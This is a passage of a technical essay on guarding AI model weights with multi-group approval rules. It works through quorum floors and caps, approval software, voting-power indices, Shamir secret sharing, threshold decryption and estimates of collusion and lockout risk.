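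A rule that requires approval from "any two groups" needs to define when a group has approved. If one person could speak for a group, two people would be enough to approve access to the weights. The example requires approval from two of a group's three members, so that one person cannot approve for a group whose members disagree.

A rule gives one group alone a veto by requiring a minimum number of approvals from that group and not from the others. If two of three directors must approve, any two can block a request by refusing or being unreachable. Some companies may prefer to give directors a right to object, so that a request proceeds unless they refuse within a set time. This avoids lockout when directors are absent, but an attacker can get a request through by keeping them from hearing about it. Splitting a key cannot enforce this rule because an objection can't make existing shares stop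 working, so software would have to impose the waiting period.

### Why caps are stricter than floors

A floor guarantees that a group takes part, while a cap limits how much one group can contribute to the total. The two differ when all three employees approve, along with one director and one outsider. These five approvals satisfy a total of five with floors of one, because every group is represented.

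Under a cap of two, the three employees count as only two. The total is

min(1, 2) + min(3, 2) + min(1, 2) = 1 + 2 + 1 = 4,

which is below five, so the capped rule rejects the request. A chief executive who controls the staff would have to win over three other people instead of two. There are 27 possible 3 + 1 + 1 combinations, and they account for the whole difference between the 108 minimal sets under floors and the 81 under caps.

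The cap also guarantees that every group takes part. Two groups can contribute at most four counted approvals, so the fifth must come from the third group. In general, with k groups, a total of t and a cap of c, each group must supply at least t − (k − 1)c approvals. Here that is 5 − 2 × 2 = 1, so a separate minimum of one approval per group would be redundant.

Caps make the weights somewhat harder to reach. Under either rule, any whole group can block access, but under the capped rule, the absence of two people from each of two groups also blocks it. Of the 126 ways four people can be absent, 18 block access under the rule with floors and 45 under the rule with caps.

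A cap must limit how many approvals count, not how many people may sign. Suppose a quorum were instead invalid whenever more than two employees approved. Two employees, two directors and one outsider could open the weights, but a third employee could sabotage their legitimate request by adding an unwanted approval. Fuji-Hara and Miao's definition rules this out by requiring that a qualified set stay qualified when people are added. A conspirator could also evade a limit on signing by keeping the third employee's approval out of the record.

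### What approval software can express

Companies that hold cryptocurrency already use software with group rules because a transfer, like an export of weights, can be irreversible. Anchorage Digital, a digital asset custodian, calls its version a subquorum in the documentation for its Porto product. A rule starts with a base quorum, which is a minimum number of approvals from any of the approvers. An administrator can then add subquorums, each requiring a minimum number of approvals from a chosen list of people.

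Anchorage requires approval from every subquorum. In one example, an operation needs two of seven people overall, at least one of three representatives from one organisation and at least one of two from another. The software can therefore directly express a minimum for each group, an overall minimum combined with group minimums, and a veto for one group. In another example, one group has a single member, who must approve every operation and so can block any of them alone. A company guarding weights should avoid single-member groups.

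Anchorage warns users that subquorums cannot set a cap, cannot express "either group" and cannot contain other subquorums. The warning about caps is right for a subquorum made up of the group that the company wants to limit. But a floor on everyone else can have the same effect. If the total is five and at least three approvals must come from directors or outsiders, employees can supply no more than two of the five that count. Algebraically,

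min(s, 2) + d + o ≥ 5 is the same as s + d + o ≥ 5 and d + o ≥ 3.

To cap all three groups in this way, the company would need a base quorum of five and six subquorums. Each group would have a subquorum requiring one approval, and each pair of groups would have a subquorum requiring three. It is easier to require only that the approvals not all come from one group, which takes a base quorum of three and at least one approval from each pair. Both methods work only if the product lets one person belong to several subquorums.

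A rule requiring approval from any two of three groups is awkward to express in these settings. A company could list all 27 of the smallest blocking sets and require at least one approval from each. This would be logically correct, but few keyholders could read the settings and recognise the rule they had agreed to.

Nested quorums express that rule directly. Privy, which provides cryptocurrency wallets for other businesses, explains in its *Overview* that one quorum can be a member of another, with nesting limited to one level. An inner quorum that meets its own threshold counts as a single approval in the outer one. The company with nine keyholders would create three inner quorums that each need two of three people, then require approval from any two of those quorums.

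In *Encoding your org chart in policy with nested key quorums*, Soon (2026) introduces the feature for Privy and describes a large transfer that needs separate approval from finance and executive leadership. In another example, a product lead and an engineering lead must both approve a contract upgrade, while a separate quorum keeps emergency authority. An emergency quorum is suspect in a rule for model weights because anyone who can satisfy it doesn't need to satisfy the stronger one, so the company has to judge the two together.

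Nesting makes it harder to require a total number of signers, because an inner quorum counts as one approval however many of its members sign. To require five people with at least one from each group, the company would add a fourth inner quorum containing all nine keyholders, with a threshold of five. The outer rule would then require all four inner quorums. The software must allow the same key to appear in more than one inner quorum.

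| Rule | Subquorums, as in Porto | Nested quorums, as in Privy |
|---|---|---|
| One from each group | Direct | Direct |
| Five people with floors | Direct | Only with overlapping quorums |
| Five counted, cap of two per group | Only with overlapping subquorums | Only with overlapping quorums |
| Three people, not all from one group | Only with overlapping subquorums | Only with overlapping quorums |
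| Any two of three groups, two people each | Possible but unreadable | Direct |
| Five people including two directors | Direct | Only with overlapping quorums |

These products control transactions, and neither company's documentation presents them as a way to guard model weights. But they show that ordinary software can enforce most of the catalogue. An AI company could use the same logic to decide when its key service may accept a new configuration, though the rule would still depend on whoever runs the approval software.

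Anchorage advises administrators to trace sample operations through the rule and check that no subquorum depends entirely on unavailable people. It lists keeping people who have left the organisation in a subquorum as a common mistake. A company with nine keyholders can run all 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of approvers through the software, including those in which an executive also holds a board seat, and compare the results with the formula.

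## Weighted shares and how much power a weight gives

The rules so far either count a signature as one approval or ignore it. A weighted rule gives each keyholder a number, called a weight, and a set of keyholders qualifies if its weights add up to at least a fixed quota. These weights are unrelated to the model weights that the key protects. A plain threshold is the special case in which every keyholder has a weight of 1.

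Much of what researchers know about such rules comes from the study of voting. Mathematicians call a list of winning combinations of voters a simple game. *A Characterization of Ideal Weighted Secret Sharing Schemes* (Hameed and Slinko, 2013) points out that the access structure of any secret-sharing scheme is a simple game, so results about voting in councils and parliaments also apply to shared keys.

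A company might give its keyholders different weights because they have unequal stakes or because it trusts some more than others. If three laboratories pay for a model in different proportions, for example, the largest payer may refuse to join on equal terms. *Crucial and Redundant Shares and Compartments in Secret Sharing* (2019) gives the example of a company vault with a quota of 5, where the owner has a weight of 5, three managers have 3 each and three shift leaders have 1 each. Two managers can open the vault, and so can one manager with two shift leaders. The owner can open it alone, which may be fine for a vault, but giving the head of an AI company that much weight would defeat a rule meant to restrain them.

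A company can also use voting weights to make up for empty seats. Suppose it wants three directors, three employees and three outsiders, with a quota of 5, but finds only one suitable outsider and gives that person a weight of 3. This keeps the total at nine without adding another independent person. The outsider and any two of the others can now approve access to the model weights, which would take five people if every seat were filled. The same three people can also block every request.

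### The same weights under four quotas

Suppose each group votes as one, and the directors have a weight of 4, the staff 3 and the outsiders 2. The directors have twice the outsiders' weight, but whether they have more power depends on the quota.

At a quota of 5, any two groups are enough, since even the staff and outsiders together reach 5, so all three groups are equally powerful. At 6, the staff and outsiders fall short, so the directors have a veto and need only one other group to agree. At 7, the directors and staff must both agree, and the outsiders never matter because with them the directors reach only 6 and the staff only 5. At 8, all three groups must agree, so they are equally powerful again.

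A group can block every request if the other groups' combined weight is below the quota. The directors hold 4 of the total weight of 9, which leaves 5 for the other groups, so the directors have a veto at any quota above 5.

### Measuring power by counting swings

The Banzhaf index measures how much power a weight gives. A group has a swing in each qualified set that would become unqualified if the group withdrew, and the group's index is its share of all the swings.

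At a quota of 6, the qualified sets are directors with staff, directors with outsiders, and all three groups. Each of the first two sets falls below the quota if either group withdraws. The third falls below it only if the directors withdraw, because the directors can meet the quota with either of the other groups. The directors therefore have three swings and the other groups have one each, or 60, 20 and 20 percent of the total.

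At a quota of 7, only two sets qualify: directors with staff, and all three groups. Both sets need the directors and the staff, so those groups have two swings each and the outsiders have none. The index is 50 percent each for the directors and the staff, and 0 percent for the outsiders.

| Quota | Smallest qualified sets | Swings: directors, staff, outsiders | Banzhaf index (%) | Shapley-Shubik index (%) |
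|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Any two groups | 2, 2, 2 | 33, 33, 33 | 33, 33, 33 |
| 6 | Directors with staff, or directors with outsiders | 3, 1, 1 | 60, 20, 20 | 67, 17, 17 |
| 7 | Directors with staff | 2, 2, 0 | 50, 50, 0 | 50, 50, 0 |
| 8 | All three groups | 1, 1, 1 | 33, 33, 33 | 33, 33, 33 |

The Shapley-Shubik index lists every order in which the groups could approve and, for each order, credits the group whose approval completes the quorum. At a quota of 6, the directors complete it in four of the six possible orders, and the staff and outsiders in one each. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) explains that this index came from the theory of games in which the winners divide a fixed prize, while Banzhaf was measuring influence over the outcome. Influence is the better fit for a decision to open model weights. Dividing a prize is closer to the case of conspirators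 who plan to sell a stolen model and split the money. They might pay more to the person they cannot do without.

Felsenthal and Machover also warn against looking only at the percentages. In the table, the outsiders have 33 percent at quotas of both 5 and 8, but access is much harder to get at 8. Of the eight possible combinations of approving groups, counting the one in which nobody approves, four allow access to the model weights at a quota of 5 and only one does at 8.

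Two measures that the sociologist James Coleman proposed in 1971 show the difference. The power to prevent action is the fraction of qualified sets that would no longer qualify if a group withdrew. For the outsiders, it rises from 2 out of 4 at a quota of 5 to 1 out of 1 at a quota of 8. The power to initiate action is the fraction of failing combinations that would qualify if the group joined, and for the outsiders it falls from 2 out of 4 to 1 out of 7. For a key, the first measure indicates how badly a group's absence could lock the company out, and the second indicates how useful the group would be to conspirators who had started without it.

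All these measures treat every combination of approvals as equally likely, as if each group decided by tossing a coin. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested that assumption on American and European elections and rejected it. It also fails for keyholders who conspire, because they do not decide independently. An index can therefore be used to find a badly written rule, such as one in which the outsiders' approval never affects the result, but not to estimate the chance of capture.

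### Luxembourg's vote

Groups without power also occur in real voting systems. From 1958 to 1972, the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, used weighted votes. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes.

Luxembourg's vote could never change the result. As *Key drivers of EU budget allocation* (2015) notes, the other five countries each had an even number of votes, so any combination of them had an even total. If that total was 12 or more, the proposal passed without Luxembourg. If it was 10 or less, Luxembourg's one vote could not bring it to 12. *Switching-Algebraic Calculation of Banzhaf Voting Indices* (2023) lists the smallest winning combinations, which were the three large countries together, or any two of them with Belgium and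 the Netherlands.

A quota of either 11 or 13 would have given Luxembourg some power, since 10 + 1 reaches 11 and 12 + 1 reaches 13. The problem would not have been visible from the weights alone. Gelman and colleagues give a similar example of four voters with weights of 12, 9, 6 and 2 who decide by majority. The last voter never matters, and the other three have equal power.

The usual account of Luxembourg, however, omits a second voting rule. According to *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018), 12 votes were enough only when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive. For other weighted votes, the treaty also required the approval of at least four of the six countries. France, Germany and Italy had 12 votes between them but were only three countries, so Luxembourg could have influence as the fourth, even though its weight gave it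 none.

When the Community grew to nine members in 1973, Luxembourg received 2 of 58 votes under a new rule with a quota of 41, according to CVCE's *Evolution of qualified majority voting in the Council*. Its share of the votes fell from 5.9 to 3.4 percent, but its power rose from zero. The four largest countries had 40 votes together, so Luxembourg's votes could take them past the quota. Brams and Affuso described this paradox in 1976, as *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) recounts. Adding a keyholder can likewise change the power of existing keyholders whose weights stay the same.

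Private agreements can also change how much power a voting weight gives. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* considers a case in which Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg settled their position by a two-of-three vote and then cast their five votes together. Any three of the four resulting players (this bloc and the three large countries) could then pass a proposal, and Luxembourg would have had as much power as Belgium. This case is hypothetical, though based on the three countries' close ties. Such pacts are a risk for anyone who sets voting weights, because keyholders could make one without telling the company.

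### Why weights cannot replace a floor

Despite their flexibility, weights cannot produce the simplest group rule, which requires at least one approval from each of three groups of three. This is true even if every keyholder has a different weight.

Call the directors D1, D2 and D3, the employees S1, S2 and S3, and the outsiders O1, O2 and O3. Suppose some weights and a quota q did express the rule.

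1. The sets {D1, S1, O1} and {D2, S2, O2} both qualify, so each has a total weight of at least q. Together they weigh at least 2q.
2. Exchange D1 for S2. The sets become {S2, S1, O1}, which has no director, and {D2, D1, O2}, which has no employee.
3. Neither new set qualifies, so each weighs less than q. Together they weigh less than 2q.
4. But the same six people are in the two sets before and after the exchange, so the combined weight cannot have changed. This is a contradiction, so no such weights exist.

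In practice, any weights that let every legitimate quorum approve access will also let some set of people that leaves out a group approve it. Giving people several shares of a key does not help, because it is only another way of assigning weights.

Alan Taylor and William Zwicker turned this kind of argument into a general test, described in *Characterization of threshold functions* (Freixas, Freixas and Kurz, 2016). A trade moves members among any number of qualified sets, keeping each person in the same number of sets as before. A rule can be expressed with weights if and only if no trade makes every set involved unqualified. Elgot and Chow had earlier found an equivalent result while studying electronic logic circuits.

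Sometimes a one-for-one exchange does not expose the problem. For example, under the rule that requires five of the nine keyholders, including two directors, the sets {D1, D2, S1, S2, S3} and {D1, D3, O1, O2, O3} both qualify. If they exchange D2 for all three outsiders, one set has seven people but only one director, and the other has only the three directors. Neither set then qualifies, so weights cannot express this rule either. Of the rules in the earlier catalogue for nine keyholders, only the plain threshold passes the test.

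Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of inequalities, can find suitable weights or establish that there are none, so nobody needs to search for trades by hand. Each of the 512 possible sets of keyholders gives one inequality, which requires the set's total weight to be at least the quota if the set qualifies and below the quota if it does not.

Voting weights can express some veto rules. The United Nations Security Council requires nine votes out of 15, with no veto from its five permanent members. Setting aside abstentions, Freixas and colleagues express this by giving each permanent member a weight of 7 and the other ten members 1 each, with a quota of 39. If one permanent member refuses, the rest can reach only 38. Similarly, a company could require all three directors and two other people by giving each director a weight of 5, everyone else 1, and setting the quota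 at 17. One director on a long flight could then lock the company out. Voting weights work here because the rule requires every director, but they would not work if it required only two of the three.

### When to use weights, floors or both

Weighted shares make sense when approvals are interchangeable and differ only in how much they count. Partners who have paid for different portions of a model might reasonably accept one large partner's approval in place of two small partners' approvals. The company should check that no partner can open the model weights alone and that only the intended partners have a veto.

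Requiring a minimum number of approvals from each group is better than weighting shares when one group's support should never make up for another's absence. This is usually the case for model weights, because the outsider is included as someone the chief executive does not control. Giving trusted employees' shares more weight would make it easier for their approval to replace the outsider's.

Some companies will need both weighted shares and approval from distinct groups, for example a joint venture whose partners have unequal stakes but which also wants an outsider in every quorum. A combined rule is easy to state because any access structure can be written as a set of weighted rules that must all hold at once. The "one from each group" rule consists of three weighted rules, each of which gives members of one group a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, with a quota of 1. The European Union's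 present voting rule also combines conditions, which CVCE describes as approval by at least 55 percent of the member states, representing at least 65 percent of the population.

Combining a weighted rule with a floor can still have unwanted effects. In the earlier example, with weights of 4, 3 and 2 for the directors, staff and outsiders and a quota of 6, requiring the outsiders' approval leaves the staff with no power, even though they have more weight than the outsiders. The directors and outsiders together reach 6, but the staff and outsiders reach only 5, so every quorum needs both the directors and the outsiders. Lowering the quota to 5 fixes this, because the outsiders can then act with either of the other groups. A company that adds a floor to a weighted rule should therefore recount the swings before adopting it.

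## Building the rule with secret sharing

Secret sharing splits a key into shares. It can enforce a group rule through arithmetic instead of approval software.

Suppose the key is 42 and all sums are modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97. For example, 70 + 60 = 130 becomes 33. A real key would be 32 bytes long, a number of up to 78 digits, and the modulus would be a larger prime.

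### Dividing the key between the groups

The dealer, whoever splits the key, picks two random numbers, 10 for the directors and 15 for the staff. The outsiders get the remainder, 42 − 10 − 15 = 17. Adding the three parts gives back the key, 42.

Two groups learn nothing about the key without the third. The directors and staff know that their parts add up to 25, but the outsiders' part could be any number from 0 to 96, and each possibility gives a different key. All 97 keys remain equally likely, however much computing power the two groups have. *Sharing Secrets Among Friends* (Schneier, 1992) describes the same method with strings of bits and notes its weakness, that losing any one part loses the secret.

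If every member of a group holds a copy of the group's part, the rule requires at least one person from each group. To require two of the three employees, the dealer must split the 15 again, using a method Shamir introduced in *How to Share a Secret* (1979).

The dealer picks a random slope, here 7, and uses the line f(x) = 15 + 7x. The three employees receive its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 22, 29 and 36. Two points determine a line, so any two employees can work out its value at x = 0, which is 15. The first two calculate 2 × 22 − 29 = 15, and the last two calculate 3 × 29 − 2 × 36 = 15.

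An employee who holds only the 22 cannot rule out any value for the staff's part, because each value has one matching slope. If the part were 90, for example, the slope would be 29, because 90 + 29 = 119, which is 22 modulo 97.

The dealer can split the directors' 10 and the outsiders' 17 in the same way, so that opening the weights takes two people from each group. For a threshold of k people, Shamir replaces the line with a curve that any k points determine but k − 1 points do not. He contrasts this with using ordinary padlocks on a cabinet that any six of eleven scientists must be able to open. That would take 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. With Shamir's method, each would hold one number no longer than the secret.

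### Five people, with at least one from each group

The earlier rule requires five approvals in total, with at least one from each group, and can be built by combining the two methods. The dealer writes the key as a sum of four parts. The directors' part is 10, the staff's is 15 and the outsiders' is 50, and every member of a group holds a copy of that group's part. The fourth part is 64, because 10 + 15 + 50 + 64 = 139, which is 42 modulo 97.

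The dealer shares the 64 among all nine people with a threshold of five, using the curve

f(x) = 64 + 2x + 5x² + x³ + 3x⁴.

| Keyholder | Group | Group's part | Share of the fourth part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Director | 10 | 75 |
| 2 | Employee | 15 | 47 |
| 3 | Outsider | 50 | 94 |
| 4 | Director | 10 | 14 |
| 5 | Employee | 15 | 65 |
| 6 | Outsider | 50 | 92 |
| 7 | Director | 10 | 12 |
| 8 | Employee | 15 | 8 |
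| 9 | Outsider | 50 | 44 |

If keyholders 1 to 5 approve, they calculate 5 × 75 − 10 × 47 + 10 × 94 − 5 × 14 + 65 = 840, which is 64 modulo 97. (Another set of five would use different multipliers.) They then add 10, 15 and 50 to get 139, which is 42 modulo 97.

An unqualified set always lacks at least one of the four parts. If three directors and three employees try to open the weights without an outsider, they know 10, 15 and 64, which add up to 89, but the outsiders' part could be any value, so the key could be too. If only four people approve, with every group represented, they know 10, 15 and 50. The fourth part lies on a curve that takes five points to determine, so their four points leave all 97 of its possible values equally likely.

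This argument holds only if the dealer draws fresh random numbers for each part and each curve. Schneier warns that these schemes are only as good as the random number generator they use.

It also doesn't cover what people do with their shares. A director who gives both numbers to the chief executive has in effect approved every future request, and nobody else would know. A leaked copy of the 10 would not show which director leaked it, because all three hold the same number.

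### Other rules and the cost of building them

The same approach extends to every rule under which adding people to a qualified set never disqualifies it. *An Epitome of Multi Secret Sharing Schemes for General Access Structure* (Binu and Sreekumar, 2014) explains a method by Benaloh and Leichter that starts from the rule's formula. When two conditions must both hold, the dealer splits the secret into random parts that add up to it, and when either condition is enough, the dealer gives a copy to each side.

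Applied to the earlier catalogue of rules for nine keyholders, with thresholds shared by Shamir's method, the recipe gives these costs:

| Rule | How the dealer divides the key | Values each person stores |
|---|---|---|
| Any five people | One five-of-nine split | 1 |
| One from each group | Three parts, each copied to one group | 1 |
| Five people, at least one from each group | Four parts, as above | 2 |
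| Five approvals, counting at most two from each group | Seven parts: one for the total, one for each group and one for each pair of groups | 4 |
| Three people, not all from one group | Four parts: one for the total and one copied to each pair of groups | 3 |
| Any two of three groups, two people from each | A two-of-three split between groups, then another inside each group | 1 |
| Five people, including two directors | Two parts: one for the total and one shared among the directors | Directors 2, others 1 |

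The rule for any two of three groups uses two layers. The dealer uses the line 42 + 5x to give the groups 47, 52 and 57, then splits each group's number among its three members so that any two can recover it. *On the Composition of Secret Sharing Schemes Related to Codes* (Márquez-Corbella, Martínez-Moro and Suárez-Canedo, 2012) studies this kind of construction, in which one rule covers the groups and another applies inside each. This construction is the mathematical counterpart of the nested quorums that Privy offers in software.

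A cruder method splits the key separately for every minimal qualified set. The rule of five people with one from each group has 108 such sets, so the dealer would hand out 540 values, or 60 per person instead of two. For the hardest rules, every known method produces shares that grow exponentially with the number of people. *Secret-Sharing Schemes for General and Uniform Access Structures* (Applebaum, Beimel and colleagues, 2019) reduced the exponent from 0.994 to 0.892 times the number of people, but the growth is still exponential. A rule for nine people in three groups avoids this problem because a few conditions describe it.

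### What an "ideal" scheme saves

Cryptographers have studied rules that require approval from distinct groups since the late 1980s, under the name of compartmented schemes. *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons, 1990) gives the example of a treaty that requires two members of an American team and two of a Russian team to agree before anyone takes a controlled action. Extra approvals from one team cannot replace missing approvals from the other.

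A secret-sharing scheme is ideal if unqualified sets learn nothing and each person's share is no longer than the secret. Ernest Brickell showed in 1989 that compartmented rules have ideal schemes, but the dealer had to check a large number of combinations to find one that worked. *Multipartite Secret Sharing by Bivariate Interpolation* (Tassa and Dyn, 2009) introduced a method that lets the dealer choose at random and succeed almost every time. It replaces the curve with a surface and puts each group's points on a separate line. The paper also added rules with caps. Its method would reduce the four private values in the capped rule above to one private value per person and one public number. *Natural Generalizations of Threshold Secret Sharing* (Farras, Padro and colleagues, 2012) extended the list of group rules that have ideal schemes.

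For a single 32-byte key this saves very little. Someone who stores two values keeps 64 bytes, and even the capped rule needs only 128, which fits on a smart card or a printed sheet. Tassa and Dyn argue that security tends to degrade as the amount of secret information grows. That is a reasonable concern for someone holding thousands of shares, but a weak one for a director holding two. The simple construction uses only addition and Shamir's method, so more people can check it, and a company guarding weights should normally prefer it.

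### Weighted shares

The dealer can give a person more weight by giving them more shares. In Shamir's example, a company needs three shares to sign a cheque. The president holds three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one, so the president can sign alone.

Simmons objects that this requires the most senior people to guard the most secret material, perhaps more than they can protect. He prefers schemes in which all shares are the same size and a share's value depends on how it relates to the others. Tassa and Dyn's surfaces can do this for rules based on rank, but not for every way of assigning weights to participants.

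Often the company can use smaller voting weights. Suppose three partners hold 46, 31 and 23 percent of a joint venture and need 60 percent to open the model weights. Issuing one share per percentage point would take 100 shares. But the partners can reach 60 percent only if the largest partner and at least one other approve. Voting weights of 2, 1 and 1 with a quota of 3 give the same rule with four shares.

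With many partners of different sizes, small weights may not reproduce every qualified set. The company could then round the weights, which changes the result only for sets close to the quota. It should list those sets before agreeing, because a partner may be counting on one of them.

### Creating the key without a dealer

A dealer who splits a key sees all of it, and so does the computer that splits it. In *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes*, Ingemarsson and Simmons complained that every existing scheme was "autocratic" because it relied on one party that everyone had to trust. If the chief executive's staff run the computer that splits the key, the outsiders' shares protect very little.

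The keyholders can solve this by creating the key together. In the first example, the directors could choose 10, the staff 15 and the outsiders 17 in separate rooms. The key would be their sum, 42, a number nobody had chosen or knew.

The three employees can create their own part the same way, each acting as dealer for one random number:

| | To employee 1 | To employee 2 | To employee 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
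| Employee 1 uses 4 + x | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Employee 2 uses 5 + 2x | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Employee 3 uses 6 + 4x | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Total received | 22 | 29 | 36 |

The totals are the same shares of 15 as before, but none of the employees has seen the 15.

A dishonest participant could still sabotage this by sending numbers that do not lie on one line. *Hash function based secret sharing scheme designs* (Chum and Zhang, 2011) describes a check by Paul Feldman that exposes this. It uses two public numbers, here 389 and 16, and all arithmetic here is modulo 389. The participant who dealt the line 15 + 7x publishes 16¹⁵ = 278 and 16⁷ = 171. Employee 2, who received 29, calculates 16²⁹ = 65 and compares it with 278 × 171 × 171, which is also 65. If Employee 2 had received 30, the first result would have been 262, which does not match.

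With numbers this small, anyone can recover the 15 by trying every power of 16, but no practical method for ordinary computers is known when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. Feldman's check therefore weakens the original guarantee, because secrecy now depends on this problem being hard to solve.

The check is also useful when the keyholders open the weights. Suppose employee 2 wants to block a request without appearing to, and supplies 30 instead of 29. The staff's part comes out as 14 and the key as 41, which does not decrypt the weights. Without the check, nobody can tell who lied. Comparing each share with the published numbers identifies the false one. Simmons similarly notes that a missile crew would want to know before the launch that they had entered the right code.

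Chum and Zhang suggest a simpler check, in which the dealer publishes a hash, or short fingerprint, of every share. This catches a keyholder who changes a share later, but it does not show that the shares fit together. A dishonest dealer could therefore publish correct hashes of useless shares.

### The moment when the key is whole

Shares protect the key only until somebody combines them. Shamir described a cheque-signing machine that reads three cards, makes a temporary copy of the key, signs, and destroys the copy. He noted that the company doesn't have to protect the machine against inspection, because the machine stores no secrets. An altered machine could keep the copy, however, so the company has to protect it against tampering.

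Binu and Sreekumar point out that when people pool their shares openly, everyone present learns both the key and the shares. The quorum therefore protects the key only until its first use. After that, the company would have to encrypt the weights again under a new key, and anyone with the old key and a copy of the old files could still open them.

Threshold decryption avoids this because nobody ever rebuilds the key. Each keyholder uses a share to do part of the decryption, and combining the results reveals the message but not the key. The Elgamal encryption scheme makes this fairly simple, again with sums modulo 389:

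1. Each group raises 16 to the power of its part. The directors get 16¹⁰ = 216, the staff 16¹⁵ = 278 and the outsiders 16¹⁷ = 370. The product of the three is 25, which is 16⁴² and serves as the public key.
2. A computer that wants to lock the number 200 picks a random number, say 3. It stores 16³ = 206 and 200 × 25³ = 163.
3. To unlock it, each group raises 206 to the power of its part and gets 262, 93 and 143. The product of these is 65, the same as 25³.
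4. The number that gives 163 when multiplied by 65 is 200.

The number 42 is never computed. If a group's part needs two of three employees, squaring the first employee's result and dividing by the second's replaces the sum 2 × 22 − 29.

In practice, the 200 would be the key to one file of weights. Anyone can encrypt a file with the public key, so a training cluster could encrypt each version of the model as it saved it, without involving the keyholders. The keyholders could later decrypt one backup and leave the others encrypted. But the computer that receives the result holds the file's whole key, and whoever controls that computer can copy the key or the weights.

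The other remedy is to combine the shares inside an enclave that passes attestation, as in the approved configurations discussed earlier. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes this for an AI service whose answers other people can verify. The service encrypts customers' prompts and the model's answers, and separate key services hold shares of the decryption key. If somebody disputes an answer, a verifier starts an enclave. Each key service sends its share only after checking for itself that the enclave is running approved software. The enclave then rebuilds the key in memory, decrypts the record, recalculates the answer and wipes the key.

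The administrator of the single key service could change the list of approved software. In the design by Alves and colleagues, that administrator would control only one share of the key. But the design protects prompts and answers, not weights, and uses a plain threshold. A company could replace the threshold with a rule that requires shares from distinct groups, and would need to have a person approve the request before each share was sent. It would still have to trust the chip makers and the software meant to wipe the key.

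The two remedies work well together. The keyholders can use threshold decryption to keep their long-term key divided, and deliver the file's key only to an enclave.

### Who can override the rule

Approval software is only as trustworthy as its administrators. It can require a quorum for changes to its own settings, but someone who can edit the database directly can bypass that requirement.

Secret sharing has no such setting to edit. Even if all the company's administrators worked together, they could not calculate the outsiders' part from the other parts. This protection is the main reason to use secret sharing against insiders, but it depends on where the shares are kept. If the company's IT department manages the phones or security devices that hold all nine shares, an administrator could collect them one by one. The outsiders should keep theirs on equipment that the company neither supplied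 nor manages.

| Design | Who could get around the quorum |
|---|---|
| Approval software holding the whole key | An administrator of the software, its database or its servers |
| Shares combined on an ordinary computer | Whoever controls that computer, or kept a copy of the key from an earlier opening |
| Shares combined in an enclave | Somebody who breaks the chip's protection or finds a flaw in the approved software |
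| Threshold decryption | Nobody for the long-term key, but whoever controls the receiving computer can copy the file's key |

Each row assumes that no other copy of the key or the weights exists.

Approval software can also record who asked for access and why, impose a waiting period, let an approval expire and remove a keyholder at once. Secret sharing alone can't do this, because a share works for any purpose at any time. A company could run the approval program inside an enclave and have it check the keyholders' signatures against the group rule. Changing the rule would then also cut the program off from the key, but the protection would depend on the enclave rather than on the mathematics of secret sharing.

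For a cold backup, dividing the key is better, because the backup is opened so rarely that the inconvenience is acceptable. For live service, approval software can handle the daily work, as long as each keyholder has a share of the key that signs approved configurations.

An administrator who cannot override the rule also cannot restore the company's access in an emergency. If all three outsiders lose their copies of the 50, nobody can open that backup, even for a good reason.

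## Choosing the numbers: collusion against unavailability

A company can estimate how likely its keyholders are to betray it or lose their shares, and use those estimates to compare quorum rules. Because these are little better than guesses, the company should also check whether its preferred rule is still the best under different estimates.

### Formulas for independent keyholders

Suppose each of n keyholders would go along with an illegitimate request with probability p, whatever the others do. An m-of-n threshold is captured when at least m of them go along:

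P(capture) = sum, for k from m to n, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n, so each term is the probability that exactly k people go along.

Lockout takes n − m + 1 absences. If u is the probability that a keyholder stays out of reach for as long as the company can wait, then

P(lockout) = sum, for k from n − m + 1 to n, of C(n, k) × uᵏ × (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

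For a rule made only of group floors, the company applies these formulas to each group separately. Let Q be the probability that enough members of a group go along to meet its floor, and R the probability that too few are reachable to meet it. With three groups,

P(capture) = Q₁ × Q₂ × Q₃

P(lockout) = 1 − (1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂) × (1 − R₃)

The company can't use such a product for a rule that combines a total with floors, but it can add up the probabilities of all the qualified sets among the 512 possible.

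This example uses the usual nine keyholders, three each from the directors, staff and outsiders. It assumes, without measured data, that each has a 5 percent chance of going along with a bad request and a 10 percent chance of being unreachable. Under the "one from each group" rule, the chance that at least one of the three directors goes along is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 percent, and the chance that this happens in all three groups is 0.143³, or 0.29 percent. The chance that all three directors are unreachable is 0.1³, or 0.1 percent, and the chance of a lockout because at least one whole group is unreachable is 0.30 percent.

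The capture figures are probabilities per attempt. They assume that somebody makes an illegitimate request and puts it to all nine keyholders.

### Groups that fail together

The whole argument for group rules is that people with the same boss tend to give way together, which the formulas so far leave out. A simple correction is to assume that each group yields as a bloc with probability b, in which case all its members go along. Otherwise they decide separately, as before. Similarly, the company loses a whole group with probability g, for example because an institution withdraws its representatives. For floors, this changes the two inputs to

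Q′ = b + (1 − b) × Q and R′ = g + (1 − g) × R

If b is 10 percent and g is 2 percent, the chance that a group meets its floor for a conspirator under "one from each" rises from 14.3 to 22.8 percent, and the chance of capture rises to 0.228³, or 1.2 percent.

For a plain threshold, the conspirator's chance of success depends on how many groups yield. Under 5 of 9, exactly one group yields 24.3 percent of the time, and the conspirator then has a 3.3 percent chance of getting the two further approvals needed from the other six people. Two or more groups yield 2.8 percent of the time, which gives the conspirator at least six approvals. The conspirator's total chance of success is therefore 3.6 percent.

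| Rule | Capture, independent | Capture, with blocs | Lockout, independent | Lockout, with group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 3 of 9 | 0.84% | 28% | 0.0003% | 0.04% |
| Any 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 3.6% | 0.09% | 0.86% |
| Any 7 of 9 | near 0 | 0.49% | 5.3% | 11% |
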